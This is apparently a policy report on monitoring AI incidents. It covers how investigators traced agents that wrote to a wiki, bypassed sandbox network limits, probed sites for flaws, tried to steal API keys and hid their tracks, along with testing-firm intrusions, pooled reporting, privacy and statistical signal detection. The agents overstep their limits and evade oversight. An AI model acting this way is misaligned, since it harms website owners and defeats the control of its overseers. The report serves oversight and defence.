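The wiki investigation, published on 4 September, recovered about 18,000 posts. Most were on DSE wiki, a 25-year-old German-language site that had been edited 20 times in the previous decade. The agents seem to have been working on timed research tasks, usually with five rounds of questions. They could read web pages but were not supposed to write to them. They found a way to do so anyway and used the wiki to exchange answers, since many had the same questions. One agent posted a trick for bypassing the sandbox's network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another claimed it had worked. When the wiki's administrator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, an agent made a backup whose name began with "ZZZ".

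A week later, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, reported on the packages uploaded in May. They worked entirely from the packages, which were still public. The agents had used RubyDoc.info, a site that automatically builds documentation for Ruby packages, to run their own code. They had also tried to use a flaw that was unknown at the time to steal users' API keys, which work like passwords for programs. The agents put much of this effort into fetching web pages that British local councils had already made public.

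The earliest traces come from urlquery.net, a security service that scans web addresses. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes tens of thousands of scans that agents had apparently requested to get round limits on their internet access. On 6 March, for example, an agent was looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics. It began with a plain request for the figures, moved on to a tool that turns web pages into text, and ended by embedding a short program in a web address. In May and June, agents tried to exploit security flaws at the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA and AIHW. Cable and colleagues saw no sign that these attempts succeeded. All three began as ordinary searches for data, so a regulator that watched only cybersecurity tests would have missed them.

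Other searches found more evidence. DT Next's *How OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agents Tried to Trick a Robot Detector* describes how the startup Parse found nearly a million shortened links that agents had created during the attack on Hugging Face. Parse's engineers had started looking because they wrongly suspected that the agents had used Parse's product. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the security firm Asymmetric counted 55 websites from which agents had taken data between March and 20 September. That count alone is a poor measure of danger, because most of the data was public and reading a public page is normally harmless. The attempts to find exposed configuration files on some of the sites are more worrying.

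Publicity also led to notifications. Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* named the University of Toronto's link shortener among the sites that agents had apparently used. Satter and Seetharaman later updated the story to add that, shortly after it appeared, the university said OpenAI had now been in touch.

### Deciding whose agents they were

The wiki investigators had several clues linking the agents to OpenAI, some much better than others. Many agents used names such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone can choose such a name. Of about 17,000 edits, 98.5% came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI and many other companies use. A better clue was that, within minutes of an edit, an address that OpenAI lists as belonging to ChatGPT's page-fetching tool usually visited the same page. This points strongly to an OpenAI model, though a customer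 could have been running it.

The investigators argued that the agents were internal to OpenAI partly because running more than 3,700 differently named agents over six weeks would have been expensive for an outsider. OpenAI's safeguards for customers would also probably have blocked some of the hacking. In addition, people at internet addresses registered to OpenAI began reading the pages on 21 June, and the agents almost entirely stopped posting the next day. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own.

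Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that hundreds of RubyGems packages had "oai" in their name or author field, and that the agents had accessed 49 of the same files as the agents on the wiki. Willison (2026) finds the similarity to the wiki agents' files and methods the most convincing evidence. The attack on 11 May came almost two weeks before the first successful post on DSE wiki, so an impostor could not have been imitating those posts.

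OpenAI also confirmed part of this case. *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*, by Bueno Rebolledo, Thomas and Dey, quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents used RubyGems "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". This confirms that the agents were OpenAI's but does not address the attempted theft of keys. Kitts and colleagues do not know whether the attempt succeeded.

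Attribution is weaker for the other traces. Cable and colleagues link the attempts on AIHW and Data USA to the wiki agents through shared targets, tactics and timing, but they don't link the New Mexico attempts as directly. They are less confident about a set of scans from November 2025, which used simpler methods. Australia's deputy prime minister said that contacts with AIHW and two other sites appeared "entirely normal" and reached only public information. The scans are consistent with reaching only public information, but not with being "entirely normal", since normal visitors don't test a site for security flaws.

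Reuters reviewed findings from six investigators or groups, who all put the number of further sites above ten. One counted 18 and another 23, and Reuters could not verify every claim. Many of them had searched for text or usernames that matched the German wiki, so their results are not six independent confirmations. Such matching could also mislead if two developers bought the same research tasks from a supplier, because their agents would look for the same obscure statistics. A match would then identify the task but not the developer. Nothing suggests that this happened here, but an investigator should rule it out before naming a company based on matching searches alone.

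A regulator could settle many of these questions faster than volunteers can. Microsoft presumably has records of which customer rented a given Azure address at a given time, and urlquery.net may hold private scans the researchers could not see. The regulator would need a legal order or the company's consent to get either. With those records, an investigator would not have to infer a customer's identity from usernames and timing.

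### Comparing many models' answers

The traces that agents leave on websites show what particular agents did. A regulator can also look for weaknesses shared by several developers' models by giving the models the same prompts and comparing their answers.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They compared more than 350 models, using results from two public leaderboards and a task in which models screened CVs. For each pair of models, they measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong. On one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time. If each question has four options, two models that picked at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time.

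Models from the same developer, or with the same architecture, shared more errors. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. Switching to a competitor's model may therefore protect a customer less than it seems to.

Suppose three employers use different models, each of which wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. If the errors are independent, one qualified applicant in 1,000 is rejected by all three. If the errors coincide completely, one in ten is, and no single employer's records would reveal the problem. Correlated errors also matter when one model checks another's work, as in the log searches, because the checker may accept a mistake it would have made itself.

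The 60% figure should be treated with some caution, because part of the correlation among accurate models may reflect faults in the test. Where the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer count as sharing an error. Answering exam questions is also very different from acting as an agent. A regulator could adapt the design by giving many models the same research task in a sealed test, with permission to read but not to write, and counting how many look for a way round the restriction. This would not cover models that a developer uses only internally.

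### Measuring AI output in public repositories

Public collections of code and text can show how much AI output is in circulation. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions and ran it on tens of millions of changes to code on GitHub. They estimated that by the end of 2024 AI was writing about 30% of the Python functions that American contributors published.

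A classifier's estimate of how much code is AI-written measures exposure, which most other outside sources leave out. People wrote nearly all code from before 2020, so the share of that code flagged as AI-written is a direct estimate of the classifier's false-positive rate, although programming styles have changed since.

A classifier of this kind can detect that a machine probably wrote something, but it usually can't identify which model did. People edit AI-written code before they publish it, and newer models may write in ways the classifier wasn't trained to detect. The method also leaves out private repositories, where companies keep most of their code. A regulator could use it to find that a flaw is spreading through AI-written software, but would then have to ask developers which of their models produces it.

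### What outsiders miss

Many victims never notice an intrusion, as Anthropic found when it contacted the organisations its models had broken into. An Australian inquiry will examine why the country's security agencies missed the Medicare breach. Small organisations are likely to do worse. Agents used various sites as message boards, including a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher set up in 2008 and a 20-year-old hobbyist site about text-editing software. A complaints portal is of little use to owners who no longer check their websites, because they won't know they have anything to report.

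Some agent actions also look like ordinary human behaviour. A false tip to the police looks like a prank, and an incomplete visa form looks like one the applicant abandoned. Neither the police nor the visa office would have had a reason to report what they received to an AI regulator.

Agents can also make themselves harder to trace, whether or not they intend to. Asymmetric found that agents had opened private accounts on a web analysis service, which hid their searches, and created temporary email inboxes, one of which was set to delete itself after 48 hours. The firm could not determine whether the concealment was deliberate, according to AFP's *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says*. Even on DSE wiki, which keeps old versions of its pages, the software does not save edits of 64 characters or fewer, so some deleted pages are lost.

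Researchers' findings also depend on whom they look for. After they got a set of OpenAI usernames, web addresses and questions from the wiki, the easiest way to find more traces was to search for the same ones, which turned up more of OpenAI's agents. DT Next reports that the known activity of OpenAI's agents far exceeds the incidents at other companies. OpenAI may have had far more incidents, but its agents were also unusually easy to recognise because so many had the company's name in their usernames. An equally active group of agents from a less famous developer, with random usernames, could still be unidentified. To look for such a group, a regulator could ask a random sample of website operators for their logs and search them for automated activity of any origin.

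## Combining records from many companies

In the summer of 2026, four AI developers separately disclosed that their models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. One outside firm, Irregular, had built all the test environments, and all of them had an internet connection that the developers did not expect. Without knowing this, a reader of the announcements could have concluded that each developer had lost control of a model. A developer searching only its own logs could not have learned that its competitors had the same problem.

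### One testing firm, four developers

Anthropic found its first three incidents on 24 July and told Irregular about them three days later. OpenAI (2026) reports that Irregular contacted it on 29 July about an intrusion by OpenAI's models and mentioned related incidents at other developers in the same testing environment. Meta confirmed a case to Fortune (2026) in early August, and Google confirmed three on 18 September. Irregular said that Google's incidents involved the same security issues, and that it had notified all the relevant developers in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

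| Developer | Disclosed | Intrusions | Role of the fictional target's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July and September | Four incidents, in seven runs | Matched a real domain in at least one incident |
| OpenAI | 4 August | One website | Matched a real domain |
| Meta | 5 August | One outside company | Not stated |
| Google | 18 September | Three companies | Matched a real company; searches for the name led to the other two |

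Two other cases from the same summer do not belong in this group. OpenAI states that the Hugging Face breach and the incidents in the UK AI Security Institute's tests were separate. In the Hugging Face case, the agents broke out of a sandbox, while the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access.

The accounts differ on how much the four developers' cases had in common. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to "a single evaluation scenario", in which the fictional company shared its name with a little-known real domain. But Anthropic says its first three incidents each involved a different scenario. The Mythos 5 incident began with a setup document that told staff to install a nonexistent software package, and the internal research model found its target after scanning roughly 9,000. The statements therefore support the view that the cases shared one fault,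 unintended internet access in Irregular's environments, but the name clash explains only some of the intrusions. Calling the access "unintended" may also be too simple, since a source told Sabin that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on the testing procedures and safeguards.

Irregular held records from every affected developer, yet it did not notice the fault until Anthropic searched its own transcripts. Pooling the records then turned Anthropic's discovery into a warning to other companies, and that warning reached OpenAI within two days.

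The public had to wait much longer. On 7 August, Irregular declined to say whether any other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google was one such client, but it felt that the hacks did not require public disclosure and confirmed them six weeks later (The Irish Times, 2026, *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies*). The American state laws require reports only from developers. If they also covered firms that test models for several developers, a regulator could get all the related cases from one source.

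### What one company cannot see

Pooling records makes a rare failure more likely to appear in them. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, so a developer that commissioned only a few thousand simulations could easily have had no incidents.

Pooling also lets a regulator compare systems. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, is only partly right to argue that a single misconfigured environment is a matter of managing suppliers, not of what models can do. Anthropic later concluded that its models had shown recklessness and a bias towards evidence that justified their actions. Closing the internet connection prevents a repeat of these intrusions but does not remove those tendencies from the models.

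Records from several models in the same environment could show which ones are most likely to attack real systems. Google says Gemini stopped in all three of its cases. Claude Opus 4.7 continued in all four of its runs after recognising that the target was real, but these are too few runs for a fair comparison. Anthropic's internal research model also stopped, but when researchers re-ran it from points in the same transcript, it kept attacking in more than half of the re-runs. Irregular could provide much better evidence by reporting, for each model, how many runs reached a real system and in how many of those the model continued.

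Records of some events are split between companies. During the UK institute's tests, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public view. OpenAI's transcripts would show an agent using a token of unknown origin, and the other developer's would show an agent leaving a token behind. The institute could connect the two records because it had run both models.

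People can also divide a harmful project among several services, so that each company sees only requests that look innocent. To detect this, an investigator has to recognise the same person or project in different companies' records, using account details, payment methods, network addresses or similarities in the text. This matching will miss careful people who use different details for each service, and it may wrongly link hundreds of unrelated people who share an office network address. A match is a reason to read the requests together, but by itself it is weak evidence of intent.

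### Making reports comparable

Reports are hard to combine unless they describe events in the same terms. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, published by the OECD in 2025, lists 29 criteria for describing incidents consistently. OECD staff started with 88 candidates from sources including the AI Incident Database and a global portal on product recalls, and made seven of the final 29 mandatory. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the framework covers the system's task and level of autonomy, whether the incident involved one model or several interacting, and what the company did to limit the risk.

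The framework lets countries adapt their responses to national law, so two countries could use the same form to collect different sets of events. If one collected only deaths and the other also collected near misses, their totals would not be comparable. To count events across borders, they would need to agree on at least a few types of events that every company must report, such as an agent entering an outside system without instruction.

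Severity scores cause a similar problem when each company devises its own. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found no working criteria for deciding when an incident needs international coordination, and proposed a common framework. A regulator could avoid some of the difficulty by asking for facts instead of scores: how many outside systems the agent entered, what level of access it gained, what data it took, and how long it ran before someone stopped it. The regulator could then score every report on one scale, and rescore old reports if the scale changed.

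#### Removing duplicates

The OECD's incident monitor has two entries for what appears to be the same Meta intrusion. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) lists economic or property harm and describes changes to another company's systems, while *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) lists reputational harm and describes no damage. AI wrote both summaries. Anyone counting entries would count the intrusion twice, under different categories of harm. The AI Incident Database handles the case better by grouping three reports under one incident.

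Merging too many reports is also a mistake. A program that combined all reports with the same developer, month and testing firm would treat Anthropic's three July disclosures as one event, although the models attacked different organisations. Giving reports, events and causes separate identifiers is safer. Anthropic's cases would then count as four events with one shared cause, however many reports the company, the victims and Irregular filed.

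The records also need identifiers for victims. Irregular says that different models targeted the same real domain and that the incident involved several of its customers. The same organisation may therefore appear as a victim in several developers' disclosures, and adding up the victims across disclosures would overstate how many organisations suffered an intrusion.

#### Linking reports to model versions

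To tell whether an update made a model more dangerous, a regulator has to know which version was involved in an incident. In the Meta case, according to the AI Incident Database, reports identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1, but Meta had not publicly confirmed it. Two days after the disclosure, however, Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote in a letter to Meta's chief executive that Meta itself had named that version. A reporting form with a required field for the model version would settle such questions.

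A product name would often be too vague to identify the model involved in an incident. Anthropic's incidents involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and an unreleased research model. Developers would need to assign an identifier to every version they test or use internally, and record which tools it had and which safeguards were off. Application providers do not always know which version answered a request, so the developer should return the identifier with each answer.

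#### Counting use in the same units

Suppose two companies each report how many control incidents and how many "agent runs" they had. Company A counts a new run whenever an agent starts, even if another agent started it. Company B counts each task a user assigns as one run, however many agents work on it.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 12 | 9 |
| Runs, as each company counts them | 6 million | 3 million |
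| Incidents per million reported runs | 2 | 3 |
| User tasks | 1.2 million | 3 million |
| Incidents per million tasks | 10 | 3 |
| Agent hours | 600,000 | 300,000 |
| Incidents per million agent hours | 20 | 30 |

Company B has the higher reported rate, but Company A starts an average of five agents per task, so its rate per task is more than three times Company B's. If the regulator counts by the hour, Company B again has the higher rate, because Company A's tasks take longer.

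A customer deciding which product to use for a given job would care most about incidents per task. An engineer trying to find when agents go wrong might prefer the rate per hour or per tool call. The regulator should therefore define each unit and collect rates in several of them, rather than let companies choose the one that makes them look best.

The failure rate also depends on which runs a company includes. Anthropic's first search found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. This is consistent with Irregular's figure of fewer than one in 10,000, but the two can't be compared directly. Anthropic counted all the evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, while Irregular counted "advanced simulations" for all its customers and didn't publish the total. For a failure that requires an internet connection, the most useful denominator is the number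 of runs that had one.

### A central database

The simplest way to pool records is for companies to send them all to one authority. Its staff can then search everything at once and return to old records when a new question arises.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a database of this kind for suspected side effects. Manufacturers, doctors and patients submit reports, but the reports do not show how many people took each drug. After the blood thinner dabigatran went on sale in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. All blood thinners can cause bleeding, and doctors may be more likely to report it when a drug is new. The reports alone could not show whether dabigatran caused serious bleeding more often than warfarin, the older alternative.

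AI incident reports are few enough for a central database to work well, as long as companies submit exposure figures with them. A central copy of usage logs, however, would contain billions of conversations. It would be expensive to store and would give the government a record of people's private lives.

### Queries sent to the data

The FDA found a way to study large numbers of patients without collecting their records. Its Sentinel system, which Congress called for in 2007, works in four steps:

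1. Insurers and health systems convert their records into a common format and keep them on their own computers.
2. The FDA poses a question, and a coordinating centre writes a program to answer it.
3. Each organisation runs the program on its own records, checks the output and sends back mostly summary counts.
4. The centre combines the counts.

The FDA used a pilot version of Sentinel to compare bleeding rates in new users of dabigatran and warfarin, and announced in 2012 that the rates did not appear to be higher with dabigatran. In 2014, a larger FDA study of older patients found less bleeding in the brain with dabigatran but more in the stomach and intestines, so the early result was useful but incomplete.

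Sentinel also helped to measure a risk that a large trial had missed. The trial gave the rotavirus vaccine RotaTeq to half of about 70,000 infants and found no increase in a dangerous bowel blockage. Researchers using Sentinel's pilot system later estimated about 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 first doses. At that rate, about half an extra case would be expected among the infants vaccinated in the trial.

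AI companies would first need a common format for transcripts, covering each tool call, the agent's permissions, the model version and the safeguards in force. They would also have to run a classifier over the transcripts to find the events. A Sentinel program can count the diagnosis codes that doctors and hospitals enter for billing, but no one enters a code when an agent leaves its sandbox. If each company used its own classifier, differences in the results might come from the classifiers rather than the agents. The coordinating centre could instead give every company the same open-weight model and instructions, and plant test cases at each company to check how many the model catches.

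Sentinel also has the advantage that insurers usually lose nothing if their records show that a drug is dangerous, whereas an AI company would be searching for evidence against its own product. The regulator would therefore need to check, for instance against billing records, that companies had searched all their records.

### A trusted intermediary

US airlines pool their records through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme, which began in 2007. Airlines voluntarily provide flight-recorder data and employees' safety reports. MITRE, a non-profit, holds the data, removes identifying details and combines them with information such as radar tracks from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A board of government and industry representatives decides which questions to study. An airline can compare its own rates with the industry average but cannot see a named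 competitor's rates.

In one early study, combined data showed clusters across airlines of cockpit warnings that an aircraft was too close to the ground, including in the hilly terrain around San Francisco Bay. The clusters pointed to the routes and altitudes that aircraft were using. An airline that saw only its own warnings near one airport might reasonably have blamed its crews. The confidentiality that persuades airlines to take part also limits oversight. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2013 that the FAA's own inspectors had only limited access to the system.

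Removing companies' identities from records would be harder in AI than in aviation. Many airlines fly the same aircraft on similar routes, but there are only a few leading AI developers, and readers may recognize which one a transcript came from by the names of tools or the model's writing style. Combined figures can also expose a company's data. If only two companies contribute to a total, each can subtract its own figure to find the other's.

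Anthropic's agreement with METR on investigating the four incidents shows that a developer will sometimes give an outsider considerable access. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. But the agreement covers one company and initially lasts eight weeks. An intermediary for the whole industry would need permanent funding, secure computers, similar access to every developer, and a duty to tell the regulator about serious findings. Without such a duty, a firm that holds several clients' records may stay silent, as Irregular did in August. Irregular recommends that companies agree on a framework for sharing transcripts before the next incident.

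A regulator could use different arrangements for different kinds of data. It could keep incident reports in a central database, send queries to companies for rates and trends, and let an intermediary compare full transcripts when several companies may have the same problem.

### What developers already share

Some of the largest developers already share information about frontier risks through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, under a voluntary agreement its member firms signed in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists the participants as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

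The Forum's member firms share three kinds of information: weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks; threats from people who try to steal or manipulate models; and dangerous capabilities, including those related to weapons, hacking and autonomy. Recipients may use it only for safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, designing evaluations and preparing for incidents. The Forum says that the exchange has led to concrete improvements at member firms, but the paper gives no examples that an outsider could check.

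In May 2026, Forum members shared the information only with each other, and the Forum was still exploring whether to share some of it with governments. The paper came out before the summer's disclosures, and it is unclear whether a testing firm's misconfigured environment would fit any of the three categories. All four developers affected by the fault were Forum members. OpenAI credits Irregular with notifying it and does not mention the Forum.

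The Forum wants companies to share near misses voluntarily. It argues that sharing should not trigger a duty to report to the government, because companies would share less if it did. This concern is reasonable, but the exemption could also let companies keep serious events private. The law could say that sharing creates no new duty to report, while any event that already meets the definition of a reportable incident must still be reported.

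### Privacy and surveillance

Conversations with AI systems can reveal illnesses, debts and political views. A system that combines these records to find dangerous AI agents could also help a government find its critics. The best protection is to leave users' transcripts with the companies, let the authority run only approved queries, and publish a list of the queries it runs. The law could also bar police and immigration agencies from using the results.

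Even counts can expose people. If one query covers all users in a town and another covers all but one of them, the difference between the two counts reveals that person's record. Companies can withhold very small counts or add random noise to them, as in the private summaries that Google and Anthropic have developed, but these measures also hide rare events.

Misuse spread across several services is harder to investigate without identifying people. A technique called private set intersection lets two companies find the account details that appear in both their lists without revealing the rest, but it still identifies the people whose details match, some of whom will be innocent. No technique can stop a later legislature from allowing new uses of the system.

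A regulator could begin with records from developers' own tests, which usually involve no customers. Most of the control incidents of 2026 happened in such tests. The transcripts may still need protection. Anthropic at first withheld all but one of the transcripts from its incidents to protect the victims.

### Trade secrets and competition law

Transcripts can reveal a developer's internal tools, its training tasks and the progress of an unreleased model. Exposure figures can reveal how quickly its business is growing. An intermediary can keep these details from competitors, and the regulator can publish ranges or combined totals. American public records law also exempts confidential commercial information from disclosure. But there are so few developers that competitors may still guess which one a published finding describes. The regulator itself needs the company's name, because it cannot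 order an anonymous developer to fix a problem.

Companies that share records may run into competition law, because rivals can use shared information to coordinate. The risk is small for descriptions of a jailbreak or a faulty sandbox and greater for release dates and usage figures. The Forum says it designed its system to comply with antitrust law. A 2015 American law exempted the exchange of information about cyber threats from antitrust law, but Congress gave that law an expiry date, and an AI agent's own misconduct might not count as a cyber threat.

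Reporting to a regulator under a legal duty carries less antitrust risk than sharing with competitors. It is harder to say what companies may do after a shared warning. If pooled evidence suggested that every developer should delay a certain kind of model, an agreement to wait could look like an unlawful restriction of supply, even if it was made for safety reasons. A regulator with the power to order the delay could remove much of that doubt by doing so.

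### A collection of dangerous details

A database of successful jailbreaks, sandbox escapes and requests for help with weapons would be valuable to criminals and hostile states. AI agents could also try to break into it. OpenAI's agents apparently broke into Hugging Face to do well on a test, and a database of ways to defeat tests would be at least as useful to them.

The authority can reduce the danger by storing short descriptions centrally and leaving full transcripts with the companies until an investigator needs them. It can also let only a few people read the most sensitive material, on computers without an internet connection, and delete what it no longer needs. But investigators often recognise a common cause from specific details, such as an exact command or the name of a software package. If a description is vague enough to be useless to an attacker, investigators may not be able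 to tell from it that two companies have the same problem.

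## Telling a real signal from noise

A regulator that has pooled reports from many companies can watch for increases in their number. An increase may mean that a system has become more dangerous, but it may also mean only that more people use it or that people report more of its failures.

### What a count consists of

For any kind of event,

reports = exposure × true event rate × reporting probability.

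The reporting probability is the share of events that are reported to the regulator. As an invented example, suppose that reports of agents deleting files rise from 40 one year to 120 the next, while use of the agents doubles and press coverage raises the reporting probability from 10% to 20%. The 40 reports then represent 400 events, and the 120 represent 600. Events have risen by half while use has doubled, so the number of events per use has fallen by a quarter even though reports have tripled.

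A steady count of reports can mislead too. If a company makes its complaint form harder to find, the share of incidents that users report might drop from 10% to 5%. If the company still receives 40 reports a year and use hasn't changed, the true incident rate has doubled.

Companies can supply exposure figures, but the regulator seldom knows the reporting probability. If that probability stays the same, the regulator can still measure a trend by dividing the growth in reports by the growth in use, because the unknown value cancels out. In both examples the probability changed, so this method would have given the wrong answer.

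### Comparing systems without exposure data

Drug regulators often don't know how many people took a medicine. They therefore use disproportionality analysis, which compares the mix of reports about one drug with the mix of reports about all the others. The same calculation works for AI systems, as in this invented example:

| | Reports of harm X | Other reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
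| All other systems | 100 | 19,900 | 20,000 |

Harm X makes up 3% of the reports about System A and 0.5% of the reports about other systems, which gives a proportional reporting ratio of 6 (3% divided by 0.5%). *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) gives a common rule for flagging a result, which requires at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-square statistic of at least 4. Chi-square measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce. System A's chi-square is about 93, so the result easily qualifies.

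The method needs no exposure data because exposure scales both numbers in the share equally. If twice as many people used System A, it would have about 60 reports of harm X among 2,000, and the ratio would still be 6. The ratio also stays the same if System A's users are unusually willing to complain about everything, but it rises if a news story makes them more willing to complain about harm X in particular.

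Reports about unrelated problems can also change the ratio. If a login fault brought in another 5,000 complaints about System A, harm X would make up 30 of 6,000 reports, or 0.5%, and the signal would vanish. Drug researchers call this masking. The ratio also misses a harm that every system causes equally often, because no system stands out. This gap is a serious weakness for AI, because models from different developers tend to make the same mistakes.

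*Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* explains that the reports contain no information about users who had no problem, so nobody can calculate a risk from them. A ratio of 6 therefore does not mean that System A's users are six times as likely to suffer harm X. Nor does it establish that the system caused the harm. Cutroneo and colleagues warn that published studies often overlook these limits, and that the absence of a signal is not evidence of safety. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* found that nobody had verified the vast majority of the signals it examined.

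### Splitting the reports by use

People use AI systems for different things, and some uses are riskier than others. Suppose that the regulator divides the reports in the example according to what the user was doing:

| Use | System A: harm X | All others: harm X | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companionship chats | 29 of 290 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 1 |
| Everything else | 1 of 710 (0.14%) | 20 of 19,200 (0.10%) | 1.4 |
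| All uses | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 100 of 20,000 (0.5%) | 6 |

In companionship chats, System A is no different from its competitors. In other uses, its ratio is slightly above 1, but this depends on a single report. The alarm came from a difference in how the systems are used, since companionship chats account for 29% of the reports about System A and 4% of those about other systems. If harm X made up the same share of reports for System A as for its competitors within each use, the regulator would expect 29.7 reports of harm X about System A, and there were 30.

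Splitting data into groups like this is called stratification. Drug researchers face the same difficulty when a disease raises the risk of the event they are studying. Cutroneo and colleagues give the example of diabetes, which makes pancreatitis more likely. A diabetes drug can therefore seem to cause pancreatitis when the disease is responsible.

Stratification can also hide a real danger. A new cancer drug that damages the heart may look normal beside other cancer drugs that do the same. Cutroneo and colleagues therefore recommend starting with the full set of reports and using narrower comparisons as a check. In the AI example, the ratio of 1 shows only that System A resembles other companions, all of which could be dangerous. If System A's developer designed it to make users emotionally attached, that design partly explains the large share of companionship chats. Adjusting for that share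 would then remove some of the effect the regulator wants to measure.

### Small counts

Suppose a new system has few reports of any kind, and the regulator would expect 0.1 reports of harm X if the system were like the others. The regulator receives two. For an older system, it expects ten and receives 200. Both counts are 20 times the expected number, but the second is far more convincing because one or two stray reports could produce the first.

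Shrinkage methods pull ratios towards 1, most strongly when counts are small. A simple version adds 0.5 to both the observed and the expected number of reports. The new system's ratio then drops to 2.5 divided by 0.6, or about 4, while the older system's drops only to 19. More elaborate methods use the whole database to estimate how much ratios normally vary. One of these, the Multi-item Gamma-Poisson Shrinker, produces a range for each ratio, and analysts usually flag a drug only if the lower end of the range is at least 2.

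Shrinkage is sensible for harms that also have other causes, but it should not be used to discount a single report that an agent broke into a hospital's computers. In drug safety, "designated medical events" are rare, serious reactions that are usually caused by a drug. An AI regulator could keep a similar list and investigate every credible report of an event on it, whatever the ratio.

### Many comparisons and repeated checks

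A regulator that checks 200 systems for 50 kinds of harm tests 10,000 system-harm pairs. If it flags every result that chance alone would produce at most one time in 20, it will flag about 500 pairs even if no system is unusual. If 50 pairs are real problems and the test catches 40 of them, only about 7% of the flags will be correct.

Tightening the threshold from one in 20 to one in 200,000 cuts the chance of even one false alarm among the 10,000 comparisons to below 5%, but the regulator will then miss many weaker signals. The regulator can instead control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are false. This suits a regulator whose staff will check each flag anyway. Cutroneo and colleagues cite a review of 92 drug-safety studies, most of which did not deal adequately with the problem of multiple comparisons.

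Some researchers accept a signal only when several measures detect it. *Pharmacovigilance profiles of three generations of mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists and network toxicology*, a study of heart and kidney drugs, required four. This filters out some weak results, but all four measures are calculated from the same table of counts, so if publicity has inflated the number of reports, all four may show the same false signal.

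Repeated checking also creates false alarms. If a regulator tests each month's reports separately and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 46%. If it tests only at the end of the year, it may discover a real problem months late. Sequential tests allow frequent checks while limiting the overall chance of a false alarm.

One such test compares two possibilities: the rate is normal, or it has doubled. Let E be the number of reports that the regulator would expect so far at the normal rate, and n the number that have arrived. If reports arrive independently, the observed count is

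2^n × e^(−E)

times as probable under the doubled rate as under the normal one. The regulator raises the alarm when this figure reaches 20. The chance that it will ever raise a false alarm is then at most one in 20, however often it checks.

With one expected report a month, the alarm is triggered by six reports by the end of the first month, nine by the end of the third, or 22 by the end of the year. A single test at the end of the year would require 19, so checking every month raises the year-end threshold by three reports. The monthly test would take about nine months on average to detect a true doubling, but would probably detect a tenfold increase in the first month.

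E depends on exposure and on the reporting probability. If a company gains customers and the regulator doesn't update E, the growth alone will eventually trigger a false alarm in the test. A burst of reports about one event can also trigger an alarm.

### Vehicles, the best-measured case

Automated vehicles have the best safety data of any AI system. Miles driven are a natural measure of exposure, and a crash is fairly easy to recognise. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes. California also requires companies that test these vehicles on public roads to report each collision within ten days and their mileage every year.

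Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, use the federal reports to demonstrate a method that separates harm from exposure. It has three steps:

1. Analysts write a precise question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to it, which events count and over what period.
2. They estimate harm and exposure in two periods. They use direct measurements if possible, then combinations of partial sources, then experts' estimates. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, they give no answer.
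3. They compare the two trends and classify the risk.

| | Harm per use rising | Harm per use falling |
|---|---|---|
| Use rising | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Use falling | Concentrating | Receding |

If the evidence is too weak or a trend is nearly flat, the risk is "unclassifiable". The analysts also state how uncertain each estimate is, and a simulation converts that uncertainty into a probability for each class.

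Companies reported 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the vehicles drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. The number of crashes therefore nearly doubled, but crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. The simulation gives a 91% probability that the risk is "mitigating".

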